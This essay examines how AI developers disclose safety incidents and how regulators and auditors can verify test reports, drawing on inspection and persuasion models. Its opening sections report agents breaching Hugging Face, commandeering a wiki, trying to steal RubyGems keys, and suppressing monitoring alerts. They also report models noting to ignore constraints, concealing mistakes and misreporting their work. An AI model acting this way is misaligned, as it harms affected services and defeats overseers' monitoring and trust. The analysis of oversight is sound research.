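OpenAI's first account gave little detail. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to a combination of models, including "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it said this model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. It added that the agents had used exposed login details for four accounts on other services, and for a few more accounts during other tests. By then the company had promised a technical report without giving a date, and its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions, as Fortune (2026) reported. Forlini (2026) contrasted the two companies' accounts in an article headlined *Hugging Face drops in-depth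 hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

The August report was much more candid. OpenAI disclosed that it had software for monitoring models' reasoning and used it on much of its other work, but had not run it on these tests. It estimated that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this, and it makes the company look worse. Two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own report on the models' behaviour the same day.

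Of the five ways to mislead, only delay clearly applies. Part of the delay has an innocent explanation, since investigators needed time to work out what had happened and OpenAI had labelled its July findings preliminary. But five weeks is a long time for other companies running similar tests to wait for the details.

### Breakouts that outsiders found

On 28 July OpenAI said its review had so far found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. In early September the non-profit Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI agents had also taken over DSEwiki, a German website for software developers, and used it as a message board. The researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They reconstructed deleted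 pages from the site's edit history. The day after the report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

This is the clearest omission of the year, because OpenAI accepts that it kept quiet and has explained why. Company officials knew about the wiki and chose not to tell the public, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI said it did so because the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The statement of 28 July may well have been true, since posting on a dormant wiki is less serious than breaking into a company. But it could have led readers to believe there was little else to report.

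The next case emerged a week later. On 11 May, OpenAI agents had begun flooding RubyGems, a service that distributes software written in the Ruby programming language. RubyGems had to close new registrations for four days, according to Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident*. The public did not learn whose agents they were until September. The Nightingale Collective says OpenAI never told RubyGems, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, it bases this on conversations with people in the RubyGems community.

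OpenAI confirmed its agents' involvement after the researchers contacted it. This establishes the four-month delay, but not that OpenAI knew about the attack during those months. If it did not know, the failure was in monitoring rather than honesty. The company's statement was also vague. It said the agents had used RubyGems "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information", which describes the agents' goals but not what they did to achieve them. The researchers say the agents also tried to steal users' access keys.

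Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported similar incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI has the longest public record of breakouts partly because outsiders have examined it most closely. A developer with a shorter record may have safer models, or it may have searched its logs less thoroughly.

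None of these cases involves a proven lie about a test result. However, the wiki and RubyGems cases became known only because the agents had left thousands of traces on public websites, and most dangerous-capability tests leave no traces that an outsider could find.

### OpenAI's rules for disclosing incidents

OpenAI responded on 16 September with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means any behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a case, and the company's safety and alignment teams then decide whether to make it public. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no fixed deadline.

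OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack would have counted as complex. The deadlines therefore cover the milder cases, and reporting the kind of incident that matters most to the public could still take as long as it did in the summer. OpenAI also decides which category a case belongs to. Allowing more time is reasonable when another company's security is at stake, but the framework could have required a short initial notice, like the one Hugging Face gave in July.

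OpenAI published six reports along with the framework. The earliest case dated from October 2025, so the public heard about it 11 months late. According to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026), one report describes a version of Astra that left notes during training telling itself to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI counted 27 instances. Another describes GPT-5.6 Sol leaving notes about concealing its mistakes, which happened "many" times. The count of 27 gives readers some idea of the scale of the first problem, but "many" is too vague to do that for the second.

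OpenAI warned that the six cases do not show how often its models misbehave, nor the full range or severity of what it has seen. The company chose the cases, so it is not reassuring in itself that none was as bad as the Hugging Face attack. It would help if OpenAI regularly published how many cases employees had flagged, with the date and category of each. Outsiders could then see how many cases were still waiting, and attackers would learn nothing useful.

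OpenAI's framework is voluntary, so the company could abandon it or ignore it in an awkward case. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the US would not cover events like the wiki takeover, and called for broader ones. The published deadlines still have some value. When OpenAI kept quiet about the wiki, it could say that the industry had no standard for reporting such events. If outsiders uncover another simple case that OpenAI has known about for months, they can now hold the company to its own six-day deadline.

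### Disclosures that cost the developer something

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October. In internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. But it was better at completing complex tasks (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*), so OpenAI was giving up a more capable product.

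Outsiders cannot check the explanation that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, gave to the Wall Street Journal, and on its own it would be weak evidence. But they can see that OpenAI did not launch the model, and a company that only wanted to look careful could have found a less expensive way. California's law did not require a public report either, since OpenAI never deployed the model. The decision is therefore good evidence that a bad test result can stop a release at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence about how the company handles other dangers. Customers would not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason not to release this one. The decision would be harder for a model that was excellent for customers but also excellent at helping to make weapons.

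Developers also publish unfavourable findings in their own safety documents, and some are more convincing than others. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that, with the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems. This is alarming, but it also advertises a powerful product, so a reader can't be sure that OpenAI saw it as bad news.

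OpenAI had no such reason to publish another finding about Astra. Its tests showed a substantial decline in how much the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, can reveal about possible misbehaviour. Days earlier, the company had made monitoring this reasoning a central part of its response to the Hugging Face attack, so publishing the finding meant telling the public that one of its main safeguards was getting weaker. Because the finding gave customers no reason to buy the model, its publication is some of the best evidence of candour in OpenAI's recent record.

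In another case, OpenAI was making limited, monitored use of an internal model known for disproving a conjecture in geometry. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's statement that it then saw "unwanted behavior that our existing deployment evaluations had not captured". Such admissions are valuable because a system card normally shows only what the tests found. Readers who know that a developer's tests recently missed a problem can put less weight on its next clean result.

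Corrections can also show candour. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) recorded in the change log of Astra's system card that it had updated some alignment tests, and it added the model's results on the new versions in an appendix. Because the log is dated, readers can tell that the evidence has changed since the release without having to compare saved copies of the card.

Candour can also give a developer's opponents material to use against it. When California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, he cited the company's own report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A rival with the same problem and no published report would have given him less to quote. Other developers' lawyers will have noticed, and some may advise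 their clients to write shorter reports. The wiki episode gives a developer reason to ignore that advice only if it expects outsiders to find out anyway.

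## What a check costs, and who has reason to pay for it

A developer can hide a bad test result with little risk unless somebody pays to check it. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) studied what happens when one party knows a fact and another must pay to learn it. Economists call this costly state verification.

In one version, an investor backs a firm whose profit only the firm can see. An audit costs money but reveals the profit without error. Before anyone knows the profit, the two sides agree when to audit and what the firm will pay in each case. If audits follow a fixed rule, the best contract works like ordinary debt, with an audit in place of bankruptcy. The firm either pays a set sum without an audit, or reports that it earned too little, submits to an audit and pays less. Suppose the set sum is 40 and an audit costs 5. A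 firm that earned 30 asks for the audit, pays 5 for it and hands over the other 25. A firm that earned 60 pays the 40, because an audit would expose it if it claimed to have earned 30.

Townsend's investor saves money by auditing only firms that report low profits. A regulator of AI models has to check favourable reports instead, because developers seeking clearance gain by reporting good news. If most models are under the danger threshold, most reports will be favourable and therefore worth checking.

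Townsend also found that random audits can leave both sides better off than a fixed rule. But in his model the two sides sign a contract first, and the investor then carries out the audits it agreed to. A regulator without such a commitment can read a report and then decide whether checking it is worth the money.

### A regulator that checks only when it pays

Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. One party decides whether to break a rule, and the other decides whether to spend resources on checking.

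The regulator in the earlier example must decide whether to clear a model. Three models in ten are over the threshold, and clearance is worth 100 to the developer. A full check costs the regulator 5. It detects a false report nine times in ten and never flags an honest one. A developer caught lying loses its clearance and pays a fine of 100, which the regulator does not keep. Clearing a dangerous model causes harm of 200. The regulator clears every model that a developer reports as safe, unless a check shows the report is false.

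A developer with a dangerous model gains nothing by reporting honestly. If it lies, it gains 100 when the lie works and loses 100 when a check exposes it. Lying therefore gains it nothing on average when the chance of exposure is one half. Because checks miss one lie in ten, the regulator must check about 56 per cent of reports to expose half of the lies.

Suppose there are 1,000 models, of which 300 are dangerous, and developers lie about 20 of those. The regulator receives 720 reports of safety, 20 of them false. Checking a report has a 2.5 per cent chance (20/720 × 0.9) of exposing a lie and preventing harm of 200, so on average a check prevents harm of 5, which equals its cost. If developers lied less, checks would not be worth their cost, so the regulator would stop checking and developers would gain by lying again. If they lied more, the regulator would check every report and developers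 would no longer gain by lying. In equilibrium, developers lie about 20 of the 300 dangerous models, or 7 per cent, and the regulator checks 56 per cent of reports.

This assumes that the regulator cares about the whole harm. In practice the victims of an attack bear most of it, while the regulator suffers some embarrassment and perhaps a budget cut. If the regulator bears only a tenth of the harm, a successful check saves it 20 instead of 200, so checking is worth its cost of 5 only when about 28 per cent of the reports are false. Developers then lie about 90 per cent of dangerous models. If the regulator bears a twentieth, a check is worth at most 2.7 to it, even when every developer with a dangerous model lies, so it never checks and all of those developers do lie.

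| Share of the harm the regulator bears | Dangerous models reported as safe | Reports checked | Dangerous models cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 of 300 (7%) | 56% | 10 |
| A tenth | 269 of 300 (90%) | 56% | 135 |
| A twentieth | 300 of 300 (100%) | None | 300 |

In the last row, a check that costs 5 would still prevent 54 of harm on average. If 20 parties shared that harm equally, each would save only 2.7 from the check, so none would pay 5 for it. The public is in the same position, but with millions of parties.

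### Why a larger fine does not reduce lying

If a legislature doubles the fine to 200, lying breaks even when the chance of exposure is a third, so the regulator checks only about 37 per cent of reports. Developers still lie as often as before, because their rate of lying must be the one that makes a check worth 5 to the regulator, and the fine does not affect that rate.

The larger fine even increases the number of dangerous models that the regulator clears. When the regulator bears all the harm, the number rises from 10 to 13, because the regulator exposes a third of the lies instead of half. It saves as much on checks as it loses from the extra harm, so it has no reason to object. When it bears a tenth of the harm, the number rises from 135 to 179, and other people bear nine tenths of the extra harm.

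Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, set out the general rule. If an inspection costs *k* and catching an offender is worth *r* to the inspector, the rate of offending is *k/r*. If an offender gains *g* from an offence and the penalty for being caught is *p*, the rate of inspection is *g/p*. Each side's behaviour depends only on the other side's stakes. Treating an opponent who reacts as if it were a fixed risk, like the weather, is a mistake that the political scientist George Tsebelis called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy.

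Ishikawa and Fontanari think the paradox disappears when a limited number of players learn by copying whoever did better. In their simulations, heavy penalties and penalties barely larger than the gain from offending both suppressed offending, while moderate ones worked worst. But when inspectors were very scarce, offending that started out rare became universal, whatever the size of the penalty. Inspectors lose money on checks that find nothing, so they copy colleagues who have stopped checking. These simulations offer only weak support for relying on fines in AI, where there are a handful of leading developers and few regulators for anyone to copy.

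Other changes would reduce lying in the worked example. If a check cost 2.5 instead of 5, the rate of lying about dangerous models would fall from 7 to 3 per cent when the regulator bears the whole harm. This is one reason for the interest in cryptographic ways to make checks cheaper. Letting the regulator keep the fine of 100 would cut the rate from 90 to 11 per cent when it bears a tenth of the harm. But an agency funded by fines has a reason to find lies where there are none, and the example assumes this does not happen.

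### Committing to a rate of checks

Suppose instead that the law obliges the regulator to check 57 per cent of favourable reports, chosen at random. Lying now loses money on average, so every developer with a dangerous model admits it. The regulator's share of the harm no longer matters, because the law fixes how often it checks. It checks 399 of the 700 favourable reports, all of them honest. Without this obligation, a regulator that bore the whole harm made 400 checks and still cleared ten dangerous models.

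Commitment also makes the fine useful again. If the fine doubles, the law can lower the rate of checks to 38 per cent, or 266 checks, without giving any developer a reason to lie. An even larger fine would allow fewer checks.

*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this advantage "inspector leadership". The inspector becomes the leader by announcing a strategy and committing to it. One application in the paper is checking data that the inspected party may have manipulated to conceal a violation. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), the inspector has a limited number of inspections to spread over time. If it can commit to a random schedule, the other side obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. A regulator with an annual budget would therefore be unwise to let developers learn before the year ends that it has spent the money.

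A commitment to check is hard to keep because, when it works, the checks look wasteful. All 399 checks find nothing, and the regulator could save about 2,000 by quietly stopping, since developers would stay honest until they noticed. The rate of checks therefore has to be set outside the regulator's control, for instance by a statute with its own funding, and outsiders need to be able to count the checks. California's SB 53 allows the state to investigate but sets no rate, so developers there are closer to the game without commitment.

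Leshem and Tabbach, in *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games*, consider enforcement that can repair the harm from a violation. An enforcer may then prefer to wait, see how many offenders there are and adjust its effort to match, rather than commit in advance. Waiting might suit a model that runs only on the developer's own computers, since the developer can withdraw it, but it would not suit a model that anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

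### Who else might pay

Besides regulators, a customer, a rival or a research group may pay for a check, either to make a better decision or to get credit for exposing a false report. *Two Motives for Verification in Information Cascades* (Cheredina and Lukyanov, 2026) shows that these two motives lead people to check at different levels of suspicion.

Suppose each potential customer gains 100 by judging a developer's report correctly. A check costs 12. If the report is false, the check proves it half the time, and whoever proves it gains another 30 in reputation. A customer who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the report is false does not check, because the check is worth only 6.5 on average. At 40 per cent it is worth 26, so the customer checks. At 70 per cent the customer will avoid the product whatever the check finds, so the only possible gain is in reputation. That makes the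 check worth 10.5, and the customer doesn't check. At 90 per cent it is worth 13.5, so the customer checks. Moderately suspicious customers may therefore check less than customers who are either less or more suspicious.

When a check fails to find proof, the next party usually becomes less suspicious, but it can become more suspicious because paying for a check suggests that the checker had a private reason for doubt. Either way, Cheredina and Lukyanov prove that if every check has a positive cost, only a finite number will take place, and a false report can pass them all.

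The Nightingale Collective presumably improved its reputation by exposing the wiki takeover by OpenAI's agents. Reputation is a less reliable incentive to check models that are probably safe, because most of those checks would find nothing to publish.

### Reports designed to discourage checks

So far the developer has only said that its model is safe, but it can also decide what to test and how much to publish based on the checks it expects. Economists study this as persuasion, in which a sender commits to a rule for what it will disclose and a receiver responds.

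In *Information Design with Costly State Verification*, Yang (2024) gives the example of a shopping platform that earns money from every sale. A product's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and its price is 0.6. If customers cannot check quality, the platform recommends everything above 0.2. The recommended products have an average quality of 0.6, equal to the price, so customers buy them and the platform sells 80 per cent of its products.

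Now suppose customers can pay 0.01 for a check that reveals the quality nine times in ten. The platform does best if it recommends only products above 0.34 and tells customers to buy immediately when the quality is between 0.50 and 0.92. Customers check the other recommended products before buying, and these are either slightly bad (0.34 to 0.50) or excellent (above 0.92). Sales fall to about 52 per cent, and customers, who gained nothing before, now gain a little.

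The instruction to buy immediately works because few products in the middle group are worth less than their price, and those few are only slightly overpriced. Checking them would seldom save the buyer more than the check costs. Similarly, a developer could publish reassuring detail about models near the danger threshold, including a few just over it, to make a check seem unnecessary.

In Yang's example the possibility of a check improves disclosure, and other work finds similar effects. Pramanik, Roy and Venkatesh (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Costly State Verification*, study a decision-maker who sees the sender's disclosure rule and then commits to a rate of checks. The sender discloses at least as much as it would if nobody could check, because a more informative report leads to fewer checks. Matysková and Montes (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*,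 find that a sender who can disclose for free leaves the receiver with nothing worth checking. The receiver never checks, but the possibility of a check still affects what the sender discloses.

That threat helps the receiver when there are only two possible facts and two possible decisions. With more options, cheaper checking can hurt the receiver. Matysková and Montes describe a receiver who would react more strongly to full information than the sender wants. As checking gets cheaper, the sender discloses less, so that the receiver neither makes the extreme decision nor investigates further. A developer that wanted its model restricted but not banned might behave this way.

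A sender may also disclose less because disclosure is expensive. Lukyanov and Safaryan (2026), in *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking*, suggested that a sender makes vaguer claims when checking gets cheaper, because bold claims are more likely to be checked. The two economists' October paper, *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2026), gives a more qualified account. It assumes that the sender pays for public information and that readers differ in what a check costs them. If public information is cheap enough for the sender, cheaper checks lead it to disclose at least as much as before, but otherwise they can lead it to disclose less.

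Under their formulas, a fall in the cost of checking can be bad for everyone. Suppose readers think a product has a 20 per cent chance of being good and will buy only if the chance is at least 50 per cent. The company pays for a public test that proves the product bad 60 per cent of the time and otherwise raises the chance that it is good to 50 per cent. On average, 24 per cent of readers then pay for their own check, and 84 per cent learn the truth from either the test or their own check. If the average cost of a check falls by 40 per cent, the public test may no longer bring in enough sales to justify its cost, and the company may drop it. Without the test, 40 per cent of readers check, up from 24, but they are the only ones who learn the truth. The company is also worse off.

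This case may fit AI developers better than it fits a shopping platform, because disclosure can be costly for developers. A government that made checks cheaper would therefore need to keep a minimum duty to publish. Otherwise, the public might become less informed even as the number of checks increased.

It also matters who designs the test. *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification* (Chen, Hu and Yang, 2022) models a single applicant for approval, where someone chooses how much the applicant's evidence can reveal. Any choice that is best for the applicant is worst for the approver. The applicant wants evidence that identifies weak cases precisely but does not distinguish among the stronger ones, some of which should fail. A developer that writes its own tests has much the same opportunity to shape the evidence.

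Lizzeri, Lou and Perego (2026) find in *The Limits of Verifiability* that insisting on checkable evidence improves communication when the two sides want very different things but hinders it when they largely agree. Evidence can mislead without an explanation, and the explanation may be impossible to verify. A safety researcher who wants the regulator to understand a strange test result should be able to add "we think the tools were broken", even though no log can prove it.

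### What it costs to check an AI model

The easiest cost to measure is computing. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. That averages less than $2 a run, but costs vary widely. Running one leading model on a single benchmark, GAIA, can cost $2,829. In another comparison, the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent configurations, largely because of the software around the model.

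*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk, estimates that thorough and timely testing of new abilities costs perhaps millions of dollars a year. This is a small sum for a company, since even $5 million would be 1 per cent of the revenue at which California starts to treat a developer as large. A university group or a newspaper usually can't afford it, so the parties with the most reason to doubt a report are often the least able to check it.

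Someone also has to read the results. Spending ten minutes on each of the leaderboard's 21,730 runs would take an expert about 3,600 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. At $100 an hour, that would cost nine times as much as the computing. An auditor can have an AI model read the logs first and pass on the suspicious ones, but must then find out how often the model misses something. For tests involving biological weapons or network attacks, readers also need knowledge that few people have, and many of those people already work for developers.

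Checks also take time, usually just before a release, when the developer is least willing to wait. If clearance is worth 100 to the developer and loses 1 for each day of delay, the developer loses 10 from a ten-day check, twice what the regulator pays. Most of this burden falls on honest companies. The regulator that bore the whole harm made 400 checks, about 389 of them on models that were safe. Starting earlier would reduce the delay, but the auditor might then be testing a model that the developer was still changing.

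It is harder to put a dollar figure on access because the burden on the developer is mainly risk. Sharing the logs or a version of the model without safeguards could lead to theft or leaks, and it takes up staff time. The developer therefore has legitimate reasons to refuse, but it would give the same reasons if it had something to hide.

Checks can fail to deter lying when the checker has poor access. Suppose a checker who sees only the finished product exposes three false reports in ten instead of nine. Even if the regulator checked every report, a developer that lied would gain 100 seven times in ten and lose 100 three times in ten, for an average gain of 40. With a fine of 100, checks can deter lying only if they expose at least half the lies. Spending more on checks would not solve this, but giving the checker access to the logs and the unprotected model might.

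### Confirming a score and ruling out an ability

In the fictional case of the model that broke into a practice network in three of 40 attempts, a regulator could confirm the score by reading the logs or by repeating the 40 attempts with the same model and tools. At the leaderboard's average price, 40 runs would cost about $74, though an attack on a network would probably take longer than a typical benchmark task. The regulator knows exactly what to repeat and when the check is complete. If the only question is whether the model can break in at all, one genuine success is enough to show that it can.

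No number of failed attempts can prove that a model is incapable of a task. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time will fail 40 attempts in a row about once in every eight tries. To be 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below 5 per cent, a tester needs 59 attempts without a success. For a rate below 1 per cent, the tester needs 299. An even lower rate may be enough for an attacker who can make thousands of attempts.

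These figures apply only to the setup that the tester used. The result depends on elicitation, so the tester has to repeat the exercise for every setup that a capable attacker might try, and that list is open-ended. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in March 2026 that modest limits on computing power made models look less capable at cyber tasks than they were. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limits changes both the measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve.

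The relevant spending limit is also higher than what attackers can afford today. According to the same talk on rising evaluation costs, an ability gets much cheaper to use soon after it first appears. A tester who wants to know what criminals could do with a model next year may therefore have to spend now what only a large company would spend.

Testers also cannot look for abilities that nobody has thought to test. Truong, Wang and colleagues note in *Strategic Evaluation* that outside evaluators cover only some of the abilities that matter, while developers often have private tests. If evaluators publish a fixed list of tasks, a developer has no incentive to work on anything else. Drawing tasks at random from an unpublished set gives the developer a reason to prepare more broadly, but each round of testing reveals more of the set. For dangerous abilities, where a low score is the good result,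 a secret set would also make it harder to train a model to fail only the tests the developer expects.

The difference in cost affects which checks a regulator will make. Suppose that confirming a score costs 5, as before, but that a serious attempt to rule out a dangerous ability costs 50. Even a regulator that bore the whole harm would then make the second check only if at least about 28 per cent of safety claims were false, and developers would falsely claim safety for 90 per cent of dangerous models. If that check cost more than 54, the regulator would never make it. It would still be able to confirm scores, but this would not expose a developer that had tested its model weakly, because the score would be genuine.

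## What happens to a report that passes through several parties

In the examples so far, the developer reports directly to a regulator or a customer. Often, though, an auditor reads the evidence first and passes on a shorter account, so the regulator has to judge the motives of both the developer and the auditor. The developer also has to consider what the auditor will do with its report. Such chains are easiest to analyse when all the parties know what the others want, for instance when the auditor is publicly known to depend on repeat business.

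### Reports that nobody can check

Economists usually study cheap talk with a model by Crawford and Sobel (1982). In a version for AI tests, an AI model has a safety score that is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 (very dangerous) to 1 (harmless). The regulator decides how widely the developer may release the AI model, also on a scale from 0 to 1, and wants its decision to equal the score. The developer knows the score and wants the decision to be 0.1 above it, so its bias is 0.1.

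The developer cannot credibly report the exact score. If the regulator believed a claim of 0.5, a developer with a score of 0.4 would make that claim. But a vaguer report can be credible. Suppose the developer says only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at 0.3. The regulator then chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high", the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer with a score of 0.3 wants a decision of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by lying. Developers with lower scores prefer 0.15 and those with higher scores prefer 0.65. With a bias of 0.1, no report with three categories is credible.

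Now add an auditor who hears "low" or "high" from the developer and passes one of these words to the regulator. After "low", the auditor expects a score of 0.15. An auditor with a bias of 0.2 would like a decision of 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, and therefore passes on "low". An auditor with a bias of 0.3 would like 0.45 and changes the word to "high". The regulator knows this and ignores the auditor. Any auditor with a bias between -0.25 and 0.25 passes on both words faithfully, where a negative bias means wanting a stricter decision than the score justifies. The auditor can therefore be twice as biased as the developer without doing any damage, because the report is so coarse that changing the word would move the decision by 0.5, which is too far for such an auditor.

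Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013), in *Hierarchical cheap talk*, proved three general results about equilibria like this one, in which no party randomises. Intermediaries cannot improve communication, a more biased intermediary can only make it worse, and the order of the intermediaries does not matter. Because nobody randomises, each message from the developer leads to one predictable decision. The developer therefore chooses from the same kind of menu of decisions as if it spoke to the regulator directly, and an intermediary can only rule out some menus by refusing to cooperate. In the example, each intermediary cooperates if its bias is within 0.25 of zero, wherever it stands in the chain. A single auditor outside that range prevents any information from reaching the regulator, even if a later auditor is honest.

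### When a biased auditor helps

All three results fail if an intermediary randomises. The same economists' *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (2011) gives formulas for such cases. If the developer's bias is 0.3, direct communication conveys nothing, since even a developer with a very low score would say "high". If the developer instead reports to an auditor with a bias of -0.1, in equilibrium it says "low" for scores below 0.2 and "high" otherwise. The auditor always passes on "low" but changes "high" to "low" 37.5 per cent of the time.

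The regulator knows that many "low" reports started out as "high", so it chooses 0.4 after "low" and 0.6 after "high". A developer with a score of 0.1 wants a decision of 0.4 and can get it by telling the truth. The auditor is willing to randomise because after "high" it expects a score of 0.6 and wants a decision of 0.5, which is halfway between 0.4 and 0.6.

The regulator's error is the average squared distance between its decision and the true score. It is 0.083 without any information and 0.073 with this auditor. Even an ideally designed neutral mediator could only reduce it to 0.07, according to a formula that *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) takes from earlier work. An auditor with a bias of about -0.133 would also reduce it to 0.07. This fits a general result in *Communication via a strategic mediator* (Ivanov, 2010) that, whatever the developer's bias, some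 biased mediator serves the regulator as well as the best neutral one. An unbiased auditor would not help at all here, so more bias is sometimes better. Similarly, *Legislative committees as information intermediaries* (Ambrus, Azevedo and colleagues, 2013) finds that a legislature can gain by appointing a biased committee to deal with a lobbyist.

The order of the parties now matters too. Suppose the developer also hires a consultant with a bias of 0.3. If the consultant comes before the auditor, "low" means an expected score of 0.1. The consultant wants 0.4, which "low" will produce, and so passes the word on. If the consultant comes after the auditor, "low" means an expected score of 0.4. The consultant then wants 0.7 and changes the word to "high", so the arrangement fails.

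An auditor can have this effect without being biased against the developer. *A strategic mediator who is biased in the same direction* (Mechtenberg and Münster, 2012) describes an expert who stops making slight exaggerations for fear that the mediator will add to them and push the decision further than the expert wants. The mediator might be either honest or more biased than the expert, and helps only if the expert could already convey some information directly.

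Regulators probably can't make much use of these results. The best mediator removes at most a quarter of the regulator's error, and only when the developer's bias is 0.25. At a bias of 0.125, direct communication does as well as any mediator could, and from 0.5 upwards no mediator helps. Ambrus and colleagues show that slight doubt about the auditor's exact bias has almost the same effect as randomising, which makes the approach more realistic. But a regulator would still have to find an auditor whose bias fell in a narrow range, and would do better to work on getting access to the logs.

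A second auditor working in parallel may be more practical. In another example from the appendix, the developer's bias is 0.1 and two auditors each have a bias of 0.8. A report that passed through only one of these auditors would be useless. But if the developer reports to both and each auditor reports separately to the regulator, the regulator can respond to any disagreement by assuming a score of 0. Neither auditor then gains by being the only one to lie. This works only if the auditors do not coordinate and the regulator would actually carry out that harsh response.

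When several people hold pieces of the information, the receiver can also decide who reports to whom. Migrow, in *Designing Communication Hierarchies to Elicit Information*, finds that a manager does best by grouping employees with similar biases, often with a single intermediary who reports to the manager. A regulator might do better to hear separately from a developer's safety staff and sales staff before anyone merges their accounts.

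### Evidence that any party can block

The findings change if the developer sends hard evidence, such as authenticated logs, which each party can block but not alter. Buhai considers a single record passing along a path of parties whose biases everyone knows. If all the parties are biased in the same direction, the regulator can learn the truth in every case. If two are biased in opposite directions and the regulator cannot tell who blocked the record, some test results will not reach the regulator.

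In the earlier example, the risk score is equally likely to be 0, 10, 20 or 30. Suppose the developer and the auditor both want it to look low. If no record arrives, the regulator assumes the score is 30. Neither party can gain by blocking the record, because no real score is higher than 30. Adding ten more auditors who also want a low score would not change this.

An auditor might instead want the score to look as high as possible. If the regulator assumes 30 when nothing arrives, this auditor blocks scores of 0, 10 and 20. If the regulator assumes 0, the developer blocks 10, 20 and 30. In equilibrium the regulator assumes 15, so the developer blocks 20 and 30 and the auditor blocks 0 and 10. The regulator learns nothing, although genuine evidence exists in every case.

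With milder biases, the parties block less. If each wants the regulator's estimate to be only 6 points away from the truth, a developer with a score of 30 would like an estimate of 24. That is closer to 30 than to 15, so the developer forwards the record. The auditor forwards a score of 0 for the same reason. The regulator then sees the extreme results and misses the moderate ones.

An auditor biased against the developer can therefore improve cheap talk but obstruct hard evidence. An auditor friendly to the developer is less dangerous than it seems if the regulator can authenticate the logs, knows that a record exists, and assumes the worst when none arrives. But Buhai's negative result depends on the regulator not knowing who blocked the record. If it knew, it could assume a score of 30 when the developer blocked it and 0 when the hostile auditor did, and neither would gain by blocking.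 A public list of who holds each record would make this possible.

### Persuading everyone in a hierarchy

A developer can also influence the chain by designing the test. When persuasion runs through a chain, each party commits in advance to a rule for what it will disclose, and later parties can see the earlier rules. Later parties can blur the information they receive but cannot add to it.

In the earlier example, 60 of 200 models were dangerous, and the regulator would clear a group if at most 20 per cent of it was dangerous. This let a weak test get 175 models cleared, 35 of them dangerous. Suppose the report must now go through an auditor who also wants safe models cleared and dangerous ones refused, but who accepts at most 10 per cent. The auditor would withhold the report rather than help clear those 175 models, so the developers strengthen the test until only 15 dangerous models pass.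 The cleared group then has 155 models, just under 10 per cent of them dangerous. Adding a reviewer with a 15 per cent limit would change nothing, because the test already meets the strictest limit in the chain.

*Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* describes the sender's task as persuading the least persuadable individual in the hierarchy. The sender can also focus on persuading the party immediately above it, which then has to persuade the next. The paper finds many equilibria, but each party's payoff is the same in all of them.

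Mahzoon (2022), in a paper also called *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion*, shows that only the original sender needs to conceal anything. The sender anticipates what the others would accept and designs a report that they pass on in full. In the example, the auditor's strictness kept 20 dangerous models off the market, though an observer who saw it forward every report unchanged might think it was useless.

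The auditor's place in the chain matters here, even without randomising. Suppose a ministry that wants every model cleared stands between the auditor and the regulator. If the auditor passed on the stricter test's results, the ministry would mix 20 of the 45 failures in with the passes, bringing the share of dangerous models back up to the 20 per cent the regulator tolerates. The auditor foresees this and passes on nothing. Because 30 per cent of the 200 models are dangerous, the regulator then refuses them all, including the 140 safe ones. If the auditor came after the ministry, the regulator would again clear 155.

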